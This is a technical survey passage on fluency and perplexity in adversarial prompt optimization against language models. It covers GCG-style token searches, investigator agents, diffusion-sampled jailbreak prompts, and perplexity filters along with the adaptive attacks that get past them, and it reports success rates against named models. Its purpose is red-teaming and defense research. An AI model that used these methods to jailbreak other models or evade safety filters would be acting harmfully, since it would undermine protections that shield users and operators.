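*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (Meister, Wiher and colleagues, 2022) proposes an explanation, which is that natural text carries about as much information as expected from an average sample of the language. Text with much more information is hard to process, and text with much less is dull. In human ratings of stories and summaries, texts within one standard deviation of the model's average information content scored significantly higher than texts outside that range. The worst-rated texts tended to be too predictable. This supports a lower limit on cross-entropy as well as an upper one.

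The correlation of 0.94 also has limits. Three quarters of the sentences came from searches with a fluency penalty, so the test included optimized text. But each was a single sentence in the middle of a story, which left less room for repetition than FLRT's prompts of 100 tokens or more. The sample also mixed GPT-4o's fluent sentences with more awkward ones from EPO. A large difference between methods can produce a high overall correlation even if cross-entropy ranks the sentences from any one method much less accurately.

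The correlation between perplexity and fluency can disappear when text is more repetitive. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) studied ways to make models write about a chosen concept. Some methods made the models repeat the concept over and over. Across 48 combinations of model and method, average perplexity had a correlation of zero with average fluency as judged by a language model. The judge gave the same fluency score as a human rater on 1,004 of 1,188 texts, so errors by the judge probably don't explain the result.

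Four of their examples show why perplexity was so unhelpful:

| Text | Perplexity | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated many times | 4.29 | 1.5 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 1.6 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit | 17.47 | 2.9 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 3.9 |

A lower limit of 3 nats would exclude the repeated carrots, but also two good texts. The limit would have to be just above 1.5 nats to keep both, and it would probably not work for other texts or scoring models. In *Look It Up* (2026), a study of watermarks for generated text, ordinary 200-token passages written by Llama 2 had a median perplexity of 4.22 (about 1.44 nats) under the newer Gemma 4 31B. That is slightly lower than the score of the repeated carrots under a different model. Each scoring model and text length therefore needs its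 own range of acceptable values.

Macocco and colleagues found that the *type-token ratio*, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, was a better measure, with a correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency. They suggest that maximizing this ratio might improve methods for steering models. On its own, it would be a poor objective for an input search, because a list of random words with no repeats has a perfect ratio of 1. It works better combined with cross-entropy, since repetition lowers the ratio and gibberish raises the cross-entropy. People could also rate only the final prompts, which would be far cheaper than having them rate every candidate, and the search could not exploit their ratings because it would already be over.

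### Which text gets the score

Even a good fluency measure can give misleading results if researchers apply it to different parts of the prompt. Suppose a request has 15 tokens that average 3 nats, and a search adds 20 tokens that average 6 nats. The added part has a perplexity of about 400, but the whole prompt averages 4.7 nats, for a perplexity of about 110. Scoring the whole prompt makes the addition look more fluent than it is because the request is fluent.

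Scoring the added part in isolation has the opposite problem, because it ignores whether the parts fit together. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two consecutive sentences about the emperor Nero have perplexities of 77.3 and 187.9 when scored separately, but 60.6 when scored together. The sentence lengths imply that the second has a perplexity of roughly 40 when scored with the first as context. An addition that naturally continues a request therefore gets a worse score in isolation than it deserves, while an unrelated addition may get a better one.

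Thompson and Sklar recommend scoring the whole prompt, including the surrounding chat format, because a prompt is fluent only if its parts fit together. It would also help to report the cross-entropy of the added tokens given everything before them, which shows whether they follow naturally even when a fluent request improves the overall score.

Small details affect perplexity more in short texts. Wang and colleagues found that removing only the final punctuation mark raised mean perplexity from 169 to 280, although few readers would find the text much less fluent. Many input searches use only 12 to 20 tokens, so differences of this size are weak evidence of which prompt reads better.

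### Tokens that no one can type

A search over tokens can also find sequences that no typed text would produce. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (2024) gives an example in which the search chooses the tokens "abc" and "def", but the tokenizer might split the typed string "abcdef" into "abcd" and "ef". The model would then receive different tokens from the ones the search chose.

The optimizer computes both halves of its objective, the cross-entropy and the elicitation strength, on a token sequence that the model will never receive in normal use. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) found that a model's internal representation of a text changes when the text is split into different tokens.

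The usual check retokenizes only the added text, so it misses tokens that merge where that text meets the request or the chat format. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing attacks, therefore tokenizes the entire conversation at once. Across 3,000 GCG runs, this caught 2% more token sequences that are impossible to type than earlier checks did, and 94% of the runs contained at least one of them. In some cases, up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the earlier checks were impossible to type.

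Correcting these and other tokenization errors, including errors in spaces and end-of-turn tokens, raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* reports no noticeable effect from retokenizing its prompts, so the importance of the problem seems to vary, although the GCG gain came from several corrections at once. FLRT avoids most of the problem by storing each prompt as text and retokenizing it after every change.

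## Sampling prompts from a learned distribution

Text sampled from a language model rarely reaches the extremes of predictability that an optimizer can exploit. Several methods therefore define a probability distribution that favors natural, effective prompts and sample from it, instead of searching for a single best prompt. The fluency penalty already implies such a distribution.

### The penalty as a prior

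Suppose someone sees only the response *y* and has to guess the prompt *x*. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each guess:

$$p(x \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,p(x)}{p(y)}$$

The *prior* *p*(*x*) is the probability of the prompt before anyone sees the response. The *likelihood* *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target model gives this response to this prompt. Together they determine the *posterior*, *p*(*x* | *y*). In logarithms,

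$$\log p(x \mid y) = \log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log p(y).$$

The last term is the same for every prompt, so the prompt that maximizes the sum of the other two is the most probable one given the response. The penalized objective equals this sum when λ is the prompt's length *n*, so maximizing it at that weight finds the same prompt.

Smaller weights have a Bayesian meaning too. Multiplying the objective by *n*/λ doesn't change which prompt scores best, and it gives

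$$\frac{n}{\lambda}\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x).$$

Apart from a constant, this is the log posterior for someone who has seen the prompt produce the same response *n*/λ times. With 12 tokens, that is 12 times at λ = 1, and EPO's range of weights, from 0.1 to 10, corresponds to 120 down to 1.2 times. Someone might therefore choose a small weight because they want a prompt that works reliably, not only because they care little about natural text.

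None of this carries over to an internal feature. Its activation is not a log probability, so no rule determines how to weigh it against the log probability of the prompt. The activation's scale is also partly arbitrary. A researcher could double every activation of an SAE latent and halve the latent's output direction, and the autoencoder would reconstruct the same model activations. The same λ would then constrain the search half as much.

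Reusing the weight of 12 would not help. The highest activation on the published frontier for Pythia's layer-12 neuron was 6.78, and at λ = 12 a reduction of 0.6 nats per token would outweigh all of it. A researcher can still treat *p*(*x*)*e*^(*f*(*x*)/*T*) as an unnormalized posterior, but then has to choose the temperature *T*, which poses the same problem as choosing λ.

### Investigator agents

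Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a language model, the *investigator*, to write prompts that elicit a given response. Training is expensive, but afterward the investigator can propose prompts for a new response without a new search. For a response *y*, training aims to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(q) - \beta_2 H(q, p),$$

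where *q*(*x* | *y*) is the investigator's distribution over prompts and *p* is the target model. The first term rewards elicitation strength. The entropy *H*(*q*) is the average of −log *q*(*x* | *y*), which is high when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts. The cross-entropy *H*(*q*, *p*) is the average of −log *p*(*x*), so subtracting it penalizes disfluent prompts. This penalty covers the whole prompt, so β₂ = 1 corresponds to λ = *n*.

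When both weights are 1, the three terms combine into

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\log p(y \mid x) + \log p(x) - \log q(x \mid y)\right] = \log p(y) - d_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q(x \mid y) \,\|\, p(x \mid y)\right).$$

The investigator can't change log *p*(*y*), so it does best by bringing the KL divergence to zero, which means sampling prompts from the posterior.

An example with made-up numbers shows what each term contributes. Suppose the response is "over the lazy dog" and only three prompts are possible.

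| Prompt | Relative prior | Likelihood | Product | Share of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The quick brown fox jumps" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 62.5% |
| An instruction to repeat the phrase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 37.5% |
| A garbled string | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.99 | about 10⁻²⁰ | almost 0 |

With the reward alone, the best investigator always writes the garbled string. With the fluency term added at full weight, it always writes the fox prompt, which has the largest product. With the entropy term added as well, it writes both natural prompts, each with a frequency proportional to its product.

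Training begins with supervised examples, which are easy to collect because running a model forward is much easier than inverting it. For their main analysis, Li and colleagues took a million 64-token passages of web text, had Llama-3.1 8B continue each one, and trained the investigator to predict the passage from the continuation. With enough data, this stage alone would approach the posterior if both the passages and the continuations were random samples from the target model. But the passages were real web text and the continuations always used the most likely token, so the investigator learns only an approximation of the posterior, which is likely to be poor for responses that seldom follow web text.

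The next stage is direct preference optimization (DPO). The investigator writes several prompts for a response, and the target model computes the response's probability after each. DPO compares the prompts in pairs and trains the investigator to favor the one that makes the response more likely, while keeping the investigator close to a reference model. In theory this optimizes the same objective with β₁ = β₂, but some runs collapsed onto "repeat after me" prompts that contained the response. These prompts are fluent and elicit the response, but they show only that the target model can copy text from its prompt.

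To avoid the collapse, Li and colleagues adapted the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which replaces a difficult part of an objective with a straight-line approximation, solves the easier problem, and mixes the solution into the current answer. Each round trains a new investigator with the reward

$$\log p(y \mid x) - (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\log q_{\mathrm{old}}(x \mid y),$$

where *q*_old is a mixture of the investigators from earlier rounds. With a difference of 0.5 between the weights, a copying prompt with a log-probability of −10 under *q*_old gains 5 points, while an unfamiliar prompt at −60 gains 30. The new investigator therefore has a strong incentive to find another strategy. The final investigator samples from the mixture of all rounds.

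This correction disappears if the two weights are equal, so the published runs don't optimize for the exact posterior. For web text, the weights were 0.6 on entropy and 0.1 on fluency. For a 64-token prompt, that fluency weight corresponds to λ = 6.4, but the exact posterior would need λ = 64.

Li and colleagues tested the investigators on 4,096 new continuations of web text. The scores below are log-probabilities of the response, so values closer to zero are better.

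| Investigator | Average score | Best of several prompts | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | −1.229 | −0.844 | 0.897 |
| One round of DPO | −0.922 | −0.621 | 0.400 |
| Mixture of four rounds | −1.150 | −0.528 | 1.432 |

DPO gave the best single prompts but reduced their variety. The mixture was worse on average but gave the best result when Li and colleagues could choose among several prompts. For a passage about the red panda, the first round produced a near copy of the target, the second a fact sheet with the animal's size and weight, and the third the beginning of a news report about research on the species.

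They also tested the investigators on jailbreaks, taking the best of 25 prompts per case. When the target was an exact harmful sentence, the investigators succeeded on 2.6% of cases with supervised training and 98.8% with DPO. On 50 broader requests, the rates were 42% and 98%. Li and colleagues list GCG at 57% and 56% on the two tasks, but those figures come from Llama 2 and a different selection of test cases. Li and colleagues also list an existing attack that reached 100% on the broader requests, so the investigators' main advantage there is that their prompts are short and in natural language.

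Supervised training, by contrast, already succeeded on 81.7% of targets that were common misconceptions, such as the belief that red angers bulls, and the full method raised this only to 85.2%. One investigator produced a question about the visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and the model's answer included the cape's color as well as its movement. Leading questions like this are ordinary text, so an approximate posterior contains plenty of them, while prompts that make a chatbot recite an exact harmful sentence are much rarer and took optimization to find.

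After too many DPO iterations, the investigators sometimes produced gibberish, and some prompts from later rounds contained misspellings and repeated phrases. Li and colleagues attribute the gibberish to training pairs with too little variety. Another possible cause is that each iteration uses the current investigator as its reference model, so the reference can become less fluent as the investigator does.

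### When a judge supplies the reward

The likelihood of an exact response is easy to compute if the target model's probabilities are available, but testers more often care about a kind of response, which many different texts could fit. *VERA* (Lochab, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three-term objective but replaces the likelihood with a judge's score between 0 and 1 for one sampled response, so it needs only black-box access to the target. The prior is the attacking model before training.

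If the judge's score were an accurate probability, a weight of 1 would still give a posterior. But VERA is unlikely to reach that posterior, because training stops at the first successful prompt. Lochab and colleagues found that the attacking model degenerated without early stopping. The prompts may be fluent partly because training ends before the attacking model has moved far from its starting point.

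The prior can also overwhelm the judge. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained a model to sample prompts in proportion to

$$R(x) = e^{J(x)/\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma},$$

where *J*(*x*) is a toxicity classifier's average log-probability that the response is toxic, and the temperatures β and γ control the influence of the classifier and the prior. They give three grammatical prompts as an example. The classifier's contributions to log *R* were nearly equal, at −0.06, −0.01 and −0.04. The prior's were −83, −88 and −26, because the third prompt had only 10 words and the others had 16 and 17. A sampler that followed this reward exactly would write the short prompt at least *e*⁵⁷ times as often as either of the others.

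Lowering β gives the classifier more influence, but Lee and colleagues warn that the sampler may then produce disfluent text that the classifier mistakenly scores highly. They addressed this by keeping every prompt that passed a threshold on both scores and retraining the original model on all of them equally. This replaces the weighting with two hard filters, but suitable thresholds must still be chosen.

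An earlier design puts the average cross-entropy directly into the reward. Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, adapted a technique for testing autonomous vehicles that looks for failures likely to occur. Their attacking model adds text *a* to an ordinary Reddit conversation *s*, and the target model continues with *s*′. The reward is

$$R = w_1 u(s') + w_2 u(a, s') + \gamma\,\frac{\log p(a \mid s)}{n},$$

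where *u* is a safety classifier's probability that a text is unsafe and *n* is the length of the added text. The last term is the same as EPO's penalty with λ = γ. Training uses pairs of continuations ranked by this reward.

Hardy and colleagues compared the result with several other sources of prompts. One was *AdvPrompter*, a method by Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024) that trains a model to write attack text and includes a term for readability. The target was Llama-3.1 8B without chat training.

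| Source of the added text | Mean cross-entropy (nats) | Unsafe continuations |
|---|---|---|
| ASTPrompter, γ = 0.25 | 3.67 | 39.0% |
| Llama trained on toxic examples | 3.53 | 7.4% |
| Untrained Llama | 3.07 | 2.6% |
| AdvPrompter | 4.42 | 5.7% |
| Prompts written by people | 4.28 | 3.0% |

ASTPrompter had by far the highest success rate, though its text had nearly twice the perplexity of the untrained model's. The same classifier supplied both the reward and the final ratings, so some of the success may come from the classifier's errors. Prompts written by people had higher perplexity than ASTPrompter's, so Hardy and colleagues distinguish text that is likely under the model from fluent text.

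The trade-off remained when γ was varied from 0 to 1, with lower values producing more unsafe continuations and higher perplexity. Within each method, however, low-perplexity prompts succeeded more often. The two findings are compatible, because sensible prompts may generally work better, while an optimizer that has already found them can still raise its reward by making them a little stranger.

### Filling in the prompt with a diffusion model

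An ordinary language model generates text from left to right, so it can easily sample a response to a given prompt, but sampling a prompt that fits a given response is harder. A *diffusion language model* starts with masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each mask. If its training text includes questions with their answers, it learns which prompts and responses tend to occur together and can fill in either one given the other.

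Lüdke and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, sample prompts with LLaDA-MoE, a pretrained diffusion model. They place 64 masks before a fixed response, and the model fills them in over 64 steps, starting with the tokens it predicts most confidently. The procedure uses neither a fluency penalty nor access to the target model. It produces 2,000 prompts per response, which can be tried on any target.

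Let α be the probability that one sampled prompt works. The probability that all *N* independent samples fail is (1 − α)^*N*, so the probability that at least one works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N.$$

| α | 10 samples | 100 samples | 2,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63.4% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 86.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 18.1% |

A sampler can therefore succeed on most requests even if nearly all its prompts fail. But α varies between requests, so the overall success rate can level off below 100% if the sampler almost never finds a working prompt for some of them.

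Lüdke and colleagues also derive a lower limit for α. Let *q* be a reference distribution that both the sampler and the target model roughly follow, such as the distribution of text on the internet. The limit is the share of prompts under *q* that work by some margin, minus an error ε₁ for the sampler's distance from *q*. The required margin grows with the target's distance from *q*. If the share is 5% and ε₁ is 2%, α is at least 3%, and 100 samples succeed with a probability of at least 95%. If ε₁ is 5% or more, the limit is zero or negative and therefore uninformative. Nobody has measured these quantities for real models, so the derivation explains why sampling could work but doesn't predict how often it will.

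On three ordinary open models, for each request, at least one of the 2,000 prompts succeeded. On three versions of Llama-3-8B trained to resist attacks, the success rates were 88%, 98% and 100%, while GCG's ranged from 1% to 20%. With 100 prompts per request, the method succeeded on 53% of requests against GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, at its lowest reasoning setting, compared with 4% for GCG strings optimized on Llama. The sampled prompts had about the same perplexity as two collections of ordinary prompts.

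The same formula applies to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly counted one harmless reply in 1,000 as a success, 2,000 attempts would produce a false success on 86.5% of requests. Such errors are unlikely to explain the results, because an attack that randomly changes characters in a request also had 2,000 attempts and scored only 2% on the most resistant model. The judge must therefore have made very few such errors on that model's replies to those prompts.

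### Combining diffusion with a search

The later paper *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) found much lower success rates for pure sampling. It compared pure sampling with a method that adds a search to the diffusion model, testing both on 48 requests. The method starts from 80 masked tokens. In each iteration, the diffusion model proposes likely tokens at a quarter of the positions, and the search keeps the candidate with the best penalized score. An ordinary target model can't process masks, so the diffusion model quickly fills in the remaining ones to make a draft for the target to score. The search then discards the draft and keeps only the chosen token.

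| Target model | Sampling, original test | Sampling, retest | Greedy Coordinate Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 100% | 23% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 85% | 98% |
| Mistral-7B | – | 90% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B | – | 29% | 71% |

The retest limited each attack to an hour, used another judge, and ran the target models at reduced numerical precision. GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B was 25% at the usual precision and 0% at the reduced one. The low results for sampling are therefore weak evidence that the original figures were wrong, but they suggest that sampling depends heavily on making many attempts.

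Turbal and colleagues kept a perplexity penalty even though a language model proposes every token. Their objective can also include a safety classifier's score, so they had to choose how to weight the terms. In each iteration, they rescale each term to range from 0 to 1 across the candidates, then give perplexity a weight of 0.1. This makes the terms comparable, but how much one nat affects the objective depends on the other candidates in the batch.

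There is still little evidence on these methods. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, June 2026), a survey, found only four papers that used diffusion models to attack language models.

### A posterior over tasks

*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak et al., 2026) uses a different posterior. Its method, Posterior Prefix Tuning, is based on the idea that a language model infers from its prompt what kind of text it is processing. The method searches for a prompt that shifts this inference toward tasks that produce the desired output.

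One test of the method used small transformers trained on sequences of zeros and ones. In one experiment, a coin with an unknown bias generated each training sequence. An ideal model of these sequences predicts another 1 with a probability of 93% after six 1s and 99% after fifty. The method first has the transformer generate long sequences and infers tasks from them. It then reweights those tasks to estimate how a candidate prompt would change the transformer's distribution over tasks, so the search needs no further runs of the transformer.

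Posterior Prefix Tuning had mixed results against GCG. It usually came closer to a chosen output distribution on sequences in which each digit depended on the one before. But when the task was to elicit balanced brackets with a 50-token prompt, GCG succeeded 61% of the time and Posterior Prefix Tuning about 2%. Baker and colleagues note that real language models fit the method's underlying assumption only loosely. The method also has no fluency term. Its prior is over tasks, not prompts, so it favors natural text only when that text is the best evidence for the task.

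### Whether sampling removes the trade-off

Token-swapping searches such as GCG probably make the trade-off between fluency and elicitation strength look worse than it is, as the results for "evil twins" suggested. Investigators and diffusion models find many fluent, effective prompts that those searches miss, at least for jailbreaks and misconceptions.

However, the gain depends on what the learned prior covers. Lüdke and colleagues tried two other diffusion models, trained on about a ninth and a thirty-fourth as much text. The less text a model was trained on, the less successful the attack was against the most resistant targets, although the model trained on the least text also used a different training method. Training a target to refuse prompts sampled from a diffusion model substantially reduced the attack's success.

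Li and colleagues found a similar dependence when they changed the conversations used for supervised training. Their usual set came from real users and may have included human-written jailbreaks. When they replaced it with synthetic conversations, the success rate stayed at 100% on Llama-3.1 8B but fell from 26% to 0% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The prompts that transferred may have come largely from strategies people had already invented.

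In the ASTPrompter experiments, the results depended almost entirely on which model wrote the prompts. Across the same four targets, average unsafety scores were between 0.66 and 0.76 with an attacker based on Mistral-7B, but between 0.06 and 0.07 with one based on TinyLlama. Olah and colleagues had warned that a strong image prior makes it hard to tell what came from the model under study and what came from the prior. Similarly, a high success rate here may reflect the attacker's training text more than the target.

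Like restricted proposals, sampling tends to miss unusual prompts that a fluency penalty would allow. If the prior makes a word 10,000 times less likely than the alternatives, a sampler will produce it about 10,000 times less often. In a 12-token prompt, the same word adds only 0.77 nats to the mean cross-entropy, if it doesn't change the probabilities of the words after it.

All these samplers target a model's output. A diffusion model can hold a response fixed because the response is part of the text, but it can't do that with an activation. To find prompts that activate a feature, a researcher could sample ordinary text and keep whatever activates it, which is close to searching a corpus. Training an investigator with the activation as its reward might find prompts that this sampling misses, but someone would again have to choose how to weigh fluency against activation.

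## What perplexity filters catch and what they cost the search

A *perplexity filter* uses the fluency score as a defense. The defender scores each incoming prompt with a model and blocks any that score above a threshold ordinary traffic rarely exceeds. This works only if attack prompts are less predictable than what users normally send. The first filters were built to catch GCG's strings, which are less predictable. Filtering doesn't work against prompts sampled from a diffusion model, because they score about the same as ordinary ones.

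### The first filters

Alon and Kamfonas (*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, 2023) used GPT-2 to score 1,407 GCG prompts and about 175,000 ordinary ones, including chat messages, reading questions, instructions and code searches. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. Those that scored below 18 still contained GCG's initial row of exclamation marks, which has low perplexity because it is repetitive. They did not count those prompts as attacks, and every remaining GCG prompt scored above 200.

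The filter had trouble with ordinary prompts, some of which had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks. Many of these were single words or short phrases, and others contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Short texts are a problem because an average over a few tokens varies a lot. The 12-token slices of the Pile had a mean of 3.7 nats per token and a standard deviation of 1.1. If tokens varied independently, the standard deviation would be about 2.2 nats for 3-token texts and 0.55 for 48-token texts. A perplexity threshold of 1,000, or 6.9 nats, would then be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 3 tokens and almost 6 for 48.

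Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on prompts' perplexity and length. It caught 355 of the 359 GCG prompts in the test set, and their published scores imply only one or two false alarms among about 26,000 ordinary prompts. Part of this success may be specific to GCG's default settings, which add a suffix of about the same length to every request. The classifier missed all 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set.

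Jain and colleagues tested a perplexity filter the same year, using five chatbots as scoring models. The filter caught nearly every GCG prompt but also blocked 6% of ordinary instructions on average. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity in a collection of harmful requests without attack strings. Those requests are mostly short English commands, so the threshold probably reflected a narrower range of text than users send.

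A perplexity threshold works better when it is based on real conversations. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) compared queries from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with 128 strings made with a GCG-based method, and perplexity separated the two groups almost perfectly. The strings were "fingerprints" that a model's owner uses to recognize stolen copies, so a thief could use the filter to avoid answering them.

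The same work points out that perplexity is the best possible test statistic for one version of the problem. Suppose a text of *n* tokens comes either from the scoring model or from a process that picks each token uniformly from a vocabulary of size *V*. The log of the ratio between the two probabilities is

$$\log\frac{p(x)}{V^{-n}} = n\left(\log V - H(x)\right).$$

For texts of equal length, the ratio depends only on the cross-entropy *H*(*x*), so no other test can catch more random strings than a threshold on *H*(*x*) at the same rate of false alarms. This result roughly applies to GCG, whose output is close to random, but not to fluent attacks.

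### Scoring in windows

Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short attack string. Suppose a prompt has 90 ordinary tokens with a loss of 3 nats each and 10 garbled ones with a loss of 10 nats each. The mean loss is (270 + 100) / 100 = 3.7 nats, which gives a normal perplexity of about 40. A window covering only the 10 garbled tokens has a perplexity of about 22,000.

Jain and colleagues divided the text into consecutive windows of 10 tokens and blocked a prompt if any window exceeded the threshold. A garbled string can fall across the boundary between two windows. If five of its 10 tokens land in each, both windows average 6.5 nats per token, or a perplexity of about 670, and a threshold of 1,000 would miss them. Moving the window forward one token at a time avoids this and adds almost no computation, since the scoring model has already computed every token's probability. *Token-Level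 Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* goes further by trying to identify the individual tokens that belong to an attack.

Scoring prompts by window makes false alarms more likely, because each prompt has many chances to exceed the threshold. A 100-token prompt contains 93 overlapping windows of 8 tokens. If each window had a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, and the windows were independent, the filter would block 8.9% of ordinary prompts. Overlapping windows share most of their tokens, so the real figure would be lower, but a defender should still set the threshold using the highest-scoring window in each ordinary prompt. In tests by Jain and colleagues, windowed scoring raised the average share of blocked instructions from 6% to 9%.

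### Searching with the filter in mind

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defense it is tested against. A filter can block every existing attack string and still be easy to evade once a search accounts for it, so tests with old strings provide little evidence of how well a defense will work against adaptive attacks.

Jain and colleagues built an adaptive version of GCG with the loss

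$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}},$$

where the second term is the log-perplexity. With α = 0.1, almost all the resulting strings passed the plain filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. They had also nearly stopped working, with a success rate close to that of the same requests without any attack string. This α corresponds to a fluency weight λ of about 0.11, near the smallest weight that EPO uses, so even a mild penalty was too much for the search.

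Shortening the attack string from 20 tokens to 10 raised the average success rate from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the shorter strings passed the windowed filter. An attack must both pass the filter and work on the model, so fewer than a third of the shorter strings could have succeeded with the filter in place. Jain and colleagues contrast this with image classifiers, where simple optimizers quickly overcome such defenses. They suggest that the filter worked because text optimizers were weak, and warn that these optimizers might improve.

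### A filter built from pairs of tokens

The most thorough adaptive test is in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko et al., 2024). A *threat model* defines what an attacker is allowed to do. The success rates of published attacks are hard to compare because the attacks differ widely in how fluent their strings are and how much computation they use. Boreiko and colleagues put every attack under the same fluency filter and measure its computation in total arithmetic operations.

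Their filter doesn't use a neural network. It counts pairs of neighboring tokens, called *bigrams*, in a corpus of one trillion tokens. Leaving aside the adjustment that any such model needs for pairs it has never counted, the probability of a token given the one before it is

$$p(x_i \mid x_{i-1}) = \frac{C(x_{i-1}, x_i)}{C(x_{i-1})},$$

where *C* is the number of times a token or pair appears. The filter computes the perplexity of 8-token windows and uses a threshold that 99.9% of natural text passes.

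Suppose, using made-up counts, that a token appears two million times in the corpus and a particular token follows it only once. That pair contributes 14.5 nats. If the other seven tokens in the window contribute 5 nats each, the mean is 6.2 nats and the perplexity is about 490. With four such pairs in the window, the mean rises to 9.75 nats and the perplexity to about 17,000. A filter with a threshold between these two perplexities would allow one such pair in a window but not four.

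Boreiko and colleagues see several problems with using a language model's perplexity instead. Perplexities from different language models aren't comparable, so an attack could look fluent on one target and disfluent on another just because the scoring model changed. A language model's score is also hard to explain, whereas anyone can trace a blocked window to particular bigrams and look up how often they occur. Bigrams also handle repetition better, because copying a passage makes it more predictable to a language model but doesn't change the probability of its bigrams.

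A bigram model ignores everything except the previous token, so a string can consist entirely of common pairs and still make no sense, as with "of the end of the other side of the". A search that satisfies this filter may therefore produce text that seems very strange to a person or has very low probability under a language model.

Boreiko and colleagues tested GCG and a random search, among other attacks, on ten models. The random search, developed by Andriushchenko and colleagues, adds a suffix to a handwritten prompt, changes the suffix at random, and keeps the changes that make the target response more likely. The table gives average success rates.

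| Search | No filter | Filter added afterward | Filter built into the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% | about 1% | 24% |
| Random search | 89% | close to zero | 82% |

The filter stopped nearly all attacks when the searches ignored it (middle column), but it gave little protection once they had to find strings that pass it (last column). GCG then kept about 86% of its original success rate and random search about 92%. Attacks designed to produce fluent text, such as BEAST, did no better than the adapted GCG. The published GCG average of 0.09 in the middle column is probably a misprint, since the individual results average 0.009.

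That last result makes sense because making a prompt more natural doesn't help the attacker once it passes the filter, and a method that keeps proposing highly probable text misses useful strings that the filter would have allowed. Random search's large lead over GCG is weaker evidence about how to optimize suffixes, since much of that lead may come from the handwritten prompt that random search uses.

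These results look very different from those of Jain and colleagues, whose penalty made GCG almost ineffective. A bigram filter is easier to satisfy than a constraint based on a language model. A hard limit also lets the search optimize only for the target response while it stays below the threshold, whereas a penalty always favors more predictable text. The thresholds differ in strictness too, since the windowed filter of Jain and colleagues blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions.

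The filter's strictness seems to matter a lot. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their threshold so that only 95% of natural text passed, random search succeeded on about 25% of requests against Llama-2-7B. A filter can therefore substantially weaken an adaptive search, at least on a model that already resists attacks well. But a service that receives a million ordinary prompts a day would block about 50,000 of them at this threshold, compared with 1,000 at the original one.

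Even a separate scoring model adds little computation to a search. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads, so scoring a candidate with the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, adds about 2% to the computation needed to run a 7-billion-parameter target. Looking up pairs in a table takes even less. Discarding candidates adds more computation than scoring them, because a search that discards many must propose more to make the same progress.

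### What the filter blocks by mistake

A threshold chosen on one kind of text can fail badly on another. The filter used by Boreiko and colleagues rejected 0.3% of natural text in English, 29% in German and 69% in Finnish. Presumably the corpus contained far less German and Finnish than English, so many ordinary pairs in those languages had low counts. Finnish also builds long words from many endings, and a tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to split these words into unusual pieces.

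Even a small share of foreign-language prompts would account for most of the filter's errors. If 90% of a service's prompts were in English and 10% in German, the filter would reject about 3.2% of all prompts, and more than nine in ten of the rejected prompts would be German. Using separate counts and thresholds for each language would help, but the defender would need enough text in every language that users write.

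A single typo can also push a short sentence over a filter's threshold. In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024), the sentence "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137 under GPT-2. Misspelling the last word as "goodd" raises it to 1,045, just over the threshold that worked best for Alon and Kamfonas. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the meaning but raises the perplexity only to 237. A typo in a long prompt would have much less effect on the overall average, but windowed scoring would restore much of that effect.

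### Attacks that already read well

The filter's other weakness is that many attacks are fluent to begin with. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources such as forums and code repositories. The prompts used role-play, invented personas and hypothetical scenarios, and nobody had adapted them to a filter. Pratap and colleagues tested a perplexity detector with 10-token windows at five thresholds, on six open models of up to 35 billion parameters. It flagged none of the 3,000 resulting records, 346 of which were successful jailbreaks.

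The 3,000 records all come from the same 100 prompts, and a prompt that passes the strictest threshold must also pass the other four, so the records provide less independent evidence than 3,000 different prompts would. A separate check based on token ratios filtered out 803 records. But the main finding is hard to dispute, because the prompts' perplexity was at or below that of ordinary text. Any threshold low enough to catch them would also block most legitimate prompts.

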